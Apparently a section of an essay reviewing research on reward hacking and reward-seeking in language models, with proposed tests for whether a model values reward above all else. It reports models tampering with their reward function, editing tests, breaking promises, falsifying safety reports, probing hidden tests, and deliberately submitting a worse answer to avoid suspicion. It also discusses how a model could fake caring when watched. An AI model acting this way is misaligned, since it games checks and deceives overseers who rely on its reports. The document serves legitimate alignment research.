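Models can also cheat without any special training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of simple safety tests into text games. Each game has a reward that the model can observe and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. Frontier models often earned high rewards but low hidden scores. In one game, which tests whether an agent will let people interrupt it, models got good hidden scores only because they had misunderstood the game.

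Further reinforcement learning on smaller models did not fix these failures. The models settled on a strategy that earned reasonably high reward before they had come across the safe one. This is reward hacking, but it doesn't show that the models wanted reward for its own sake, because a game's score is the obvious thing to aim for when someone asks you to play.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues studied whether small-scale cheating can lead to wireheading. They trained language models on tasks that the models could game, then gave them an opportunity to alter their own reward function. Turner says the models did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

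Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 experiments on dangerous traits in AI systems. They took seriously the finding that models can go from simple gaming to reward tampering, and that this persists despite standard countermeasures. But they noted that the tampering was rare and that nobody had confirmed it arises under natural conditions. They rated reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than how likely the behaviour is. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the newest ones.

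A model with a dominant reward motive would have altered its reward nearly every time it saw that it could do so safely. The rarity of tampering is therefore strong evidence that Denison's models had no such motive, unless they usually missed the opportunity or feared getting caught. They may still have had a weak desire for reward. Even the few that tampered may not have wanted reward, because a model that has learned to cheat might edit a reward function as it would any other file that stood in its way.

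*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) examined what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this line of work as showing that models trained to hack openly also misbehave more on unrelated prompts. It suggests that such models come to treat the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, as a separate target from doing the task.

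Inoculation prompting partly prevents this. During training, developers use the prompt to request or permit cheating, so cheating no longer goes against instructions. Cheating earns the same reward with or without such a prompt. If the prompt changes how the model behaves elsewhere, the model must have learned something that depends on more than the amount of reward.

A model that misbehaves might have learned to please the grader regardless of what people want, which would be reward-seeking, or it might have learned to break rules in general. Researchers could tell which by looking at misbehaviour that the model does not expect to be rewarded. A total hedonist would have no motive for it, so a model that sabotages a project without expecting any reward must have some other aim or habit.

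### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking directly by changing what a model believed about its grader and observing how much its behaviour changed.

Suppose a model puts single quotation marks around text in its Python code. It may do this because users like them or because the grader does. As long as users and the grader agree, its code will look the same in both cases. The researchers therefore made them disagree. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, in which the grader rewards single quotes and users prefer double quotes. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used single quotes:

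gap = rate when the grader wants single quotes and users want double − rate when the grader wants double and users want single.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so a model that almost always used single quotes to begin with could still show a large effect. They used three such coding-style choices, none of which affects whether the code works.

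The documents describe what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model has no example to copy. They also need to set two parties' preferences against each other. Early trials described only one party's preference at a time. When a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, it inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

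The researchers also tried stating the conflict in the prompt, which would have taken far fewer resources, but some models recognised the test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to users.

To check their method, the researchers trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On three other tests, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, and the original model had already favoured the grader.

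They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The model's preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. More training had apparently made the model care more about graders in particular.

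In a further test, on honesty, the model could complete a programming task only by using a tool that it first had to promise a supervisor not to use. In the fictional documents, either the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
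|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewarded completion as it had before reading any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest. One would expect this if the snapshot had already assumed that completion earned the reward. The results were similar in a test where the model could falsify safety reports for an airline.

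These results are the best evidence so far that ordinary training can make a language model seek reward. Merely learning to cheat in certain ways would not explain why the model used different quotation marks when its beliefs about the grader changed. However, the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and training a model on fictional documents may change more than the intended belief.

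It also does not show that reward was the model's dominant motive. An agent with hedonism-lite would also follow the grader's preference on quotation marks, since doing so would not conflict with anything else it cared about. The broken promises are stronger evidence, because the late snapshot usually gave up honesty for the grader's approval, but it may never have cared much about honesty. To show that reward was dominant, researchers would have to find whatever else the model valued most and show that it still chose reward.

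We also don't know why the model wanted approval. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as stopping developers from changing its values. Approval also differs from the reward signal. A model that wants a grader to judge its work favourably may have no interest in overwriting the reward signal, just as an agent that wants its button pressed may have no interest in the wire behind it.

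### Signs of reward-seeking in frontier systems

More recent systems also pay attention to how people score them. In one of several examples collected by Højmark and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated early in its training about what a grader would probably check and adjusted its work accordingly. Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Reading a model's written reasoning is therefore not enough to rule out reward-seeking.

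Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, but deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A system that cared only about its score on that task would have submitted the correct answers. A system planning for its long-term reward might hide its cheating, but so might one that wanted to avoid scrutiny for some other reason.

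Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tested the model and found that it used intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. One would expect a reward-seeker to be interested in how the scoring works, but that interest is weak evidence of what the model ultimately wanted. A student who tries to find out what will be on an exam may want the mark, the degree or just to finish the course. One could test whether such a model is curious or only wants the information for its score by letting it look at the hidden tests only after it has submitted its final answer. Looking at them then would suggest curiosity, because the information could no longer improve its score.

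Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished between tasks that were easy to hack and those that were not, and that this distinction grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so some of its success in training depended on representing the grader.

This is good evidence of reward-seeking, but a model that wanted to do a task well might also think about the grader. It might do so to work out what "well" meant, as a conscientious employee might think about what her manager would say. If such a model discovered that the grader was mistaken, it would do the task properly and accept a lower score, whereas a reward-seeking model would not.

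### Does reward hacking show what a model wants?

In his later essay on reward hacking, Turner still holds that training rarely makes reward a system's main aim. He argues that nearly all the cheating seen so far exploits badly specified tasks, which a model can do without caring about the reward signal. He sees the rarity of tampering in Denison's experiment as support for his view.

He is also not persuaded when a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems. It may also want reward as a means to something else. It contradicts his original claim only if it wants reward for its own sake, and we can't tell from its written reasoning which of these is true.

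Turner nevertheless considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, when he argued that an agent would acquire other aims before it knew anything about reward, as people do. He now accepts that this argument does not apply to language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may also have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems try to maximise reward, and may come to act it out.

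The first of these concessions removes one of the protections in Byrnes's argument. The child in the earlier example had eaten seven candies before her biology lesson, so her idea of candy kept nearly all the credit. Suppose instead that a model thinks about reward during every task from the start, that each task gives a reward of 1, and that the same learning rule applies. With one task, the idea of the task and the idea of reward each end up with a value of 0.5. With two tasks, the idea of each task ends up with 1/3 and the idea of reward with 2/3, because the idea of reward gains value from both tasks. With n tasks, the idea of reward ends up with n/(n + 1) and the idea of each task with 1/(n + 1). After training on 100 tasks, these values are about 0.99 and 0.01.

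Language models do not learn by this rule, and they may think about reward only occasionally. But the example shows how training on many tasks could make reward the strongest motive, as the o3 results suggest may be happening. Such training would not produce a total hedonist, because the agent would still value each task a little for its own sake.

The best evidence against Turner's view comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model sided with the grader on a choice of coding style, before and after this training. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The fictional documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently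 learned something more general than how to do that.

Turner is right that hacking alone does not show that a model wants reward. But in these two models, the training that produced hacking also increased reward-seeking, so observing hacking is a reason to test for reward-seeking.

He could answer that none of these models tried to control the reward signal. To disprove his prediction, a study must show that ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and that also tries to influence the signal itself. Africa and Ting's models did influence the signal, but they never faced this choice, because a model can give itself a 1 for a good summary as easily as for a bad one. The late o3 snapshot faced a choice between reward and honesty, and it did not tamper with anything.

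Turner's standard seems too strict as a test of reward-seeking in general, since a person can care mainly about money without trying to forge it. But the danger of wireheading comes from tampering, so he can reasonably ask for evidence of tampering.

### Tests that would identify a total hedonist

A system that meets Turner's standard might have reward as its main motive but not its only one. Three tests together would separate the possibilities. The table assumes that the system understands and believes each offer, and that any system with other values cares about what happens to people.

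| Test | Trained habit | Hedonism-lite | Dominant reward motive | Total hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual action stops earning reward | Continues until retrained | May continue if it also values the result | Switches to whatever still earns reward | Switches to whatever still earns reward |
| It can gain slightly more reward by letting people come to harm | Does whatever training strengthened | Refuses, at least if the harm is serious | Accepts | Accepts |
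| Two options earn equal reward, but one is better for people | Does whatever training strengthened | Chooses the better one | Chooses the better one | Has no preference |

Højmark and colleagues' experiment resembles the second test, with a broken promise in place of harm to people. None of the experiments includes the third test, the only one that distinguishes a total hedonist from an agent that cares most about reward but also cares about other things. Researchers could adapt the promise experiment to include it by training a copy of the model on documents in which the grader gives the same score whether or not the model keeps its promise. If the model then reliably kept its promise, it would apparently value honesty, or something that honesty brings, apart from the grader's approval.

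The researchers would have to make the options equally easy and vary their order and wording. Otherwise, a consistent choice might reflect an old habit or a rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order in Ring and Orseau's version of AIXI.

A model that shows no preference about promises might still care about something else, so researchers would have to repeat the test with many outcomes. They could rule out total hedonism fairly quickly, but could only gradually become more confident that a system is a total hedonist.

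If the system seemed to be a total hedonist, they would also need to check that it wanted approval for its own sake. They could try to convince it that approval would no longer affect its training, its deployment or anything else it might care about. A system that had wanted approval only to protect some other aim would then lose interest in approval.

A capable total hedonist could also pass the third test. If it suspected that the researchers were watching and would reward a system that cared about people, it would no longer expect the two options to be equally rewarding. It would choose the one that was better for people, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it cared.
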